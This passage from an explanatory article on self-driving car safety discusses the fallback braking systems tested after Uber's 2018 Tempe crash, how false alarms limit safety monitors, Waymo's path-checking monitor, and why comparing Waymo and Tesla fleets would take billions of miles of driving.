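In the 17 successful cases, the car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear. These are strong results for a system that didn't depend on Uber's classification, but they come from the manufacturer, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. The 20 variations also aren't a random sample of accidents, so avoiding a collision in 17 of them doesn't imply an 85% chance of avoiding the next accident.

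Adding a fallback system creates a new interface between it and the main system. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that their systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which command takes priority, and both systems could then run together.

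False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose it checks ten times a second and is wrong once in a million checks. It will still trigger an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is 360 stops a day. Uber added its one-second delay to avoid this problem, but the delay used up most of the time in which braking could have helped.

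A safe fallback also has to be available when the monitor triggers it. If a child steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, no monitor can stop the example car in time from 50 km/h. From 30 km/h the car can stop in about 7 metres, so a useful monitor would have to slow it before the child appears. In Tempe, the planned fallback was the operator, who had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Condon reports a related weakness in the Tesla investigation, which began with crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers to take control when visibility was poor. To give that alert, the software has to recognise that the camera images are no longer clear enough, which is itself a perception task.

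Waymo has a monitor in service that checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes the monitor as independent but based on AI, whereas the textbook design uses a small conventional component. According to the company's 2025 account, the main model produces some of the signals used to validate paths. If the monitor and the main system rely on the same representation of the road, both could miss a person who is absent from it. Waymo gives no figures for how often the monitor intervenes, how often it is wrong, or what it misses.

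### Comparing fleets

Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million autonomous miles by the end of June 2026. This can't be credited to the company's modules, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in other ways. Waymo's cars carry lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and has supervising drivers in most of its cars. The companies also operate in different places and at different speeds. Uber's 2018 crash isn't representative of modular systems in general either, because its software was an unfinished prototype.

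Tesla's change of design comes closer to a fair comparison, because the company kept many of the same cars. But the training data, computing power and software's abilities grew at the same time, and Elluswamy gave no crash rates from before and after the change.

A proper trial would run both designs on the same cars and routes, and it would need to be very large. If serious crashes happened once in 10 million miles and one design reduced them by 20%, each fleet would have to drive about 3.5 billion miles for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about 13 times the distance in Waymo's analysis.
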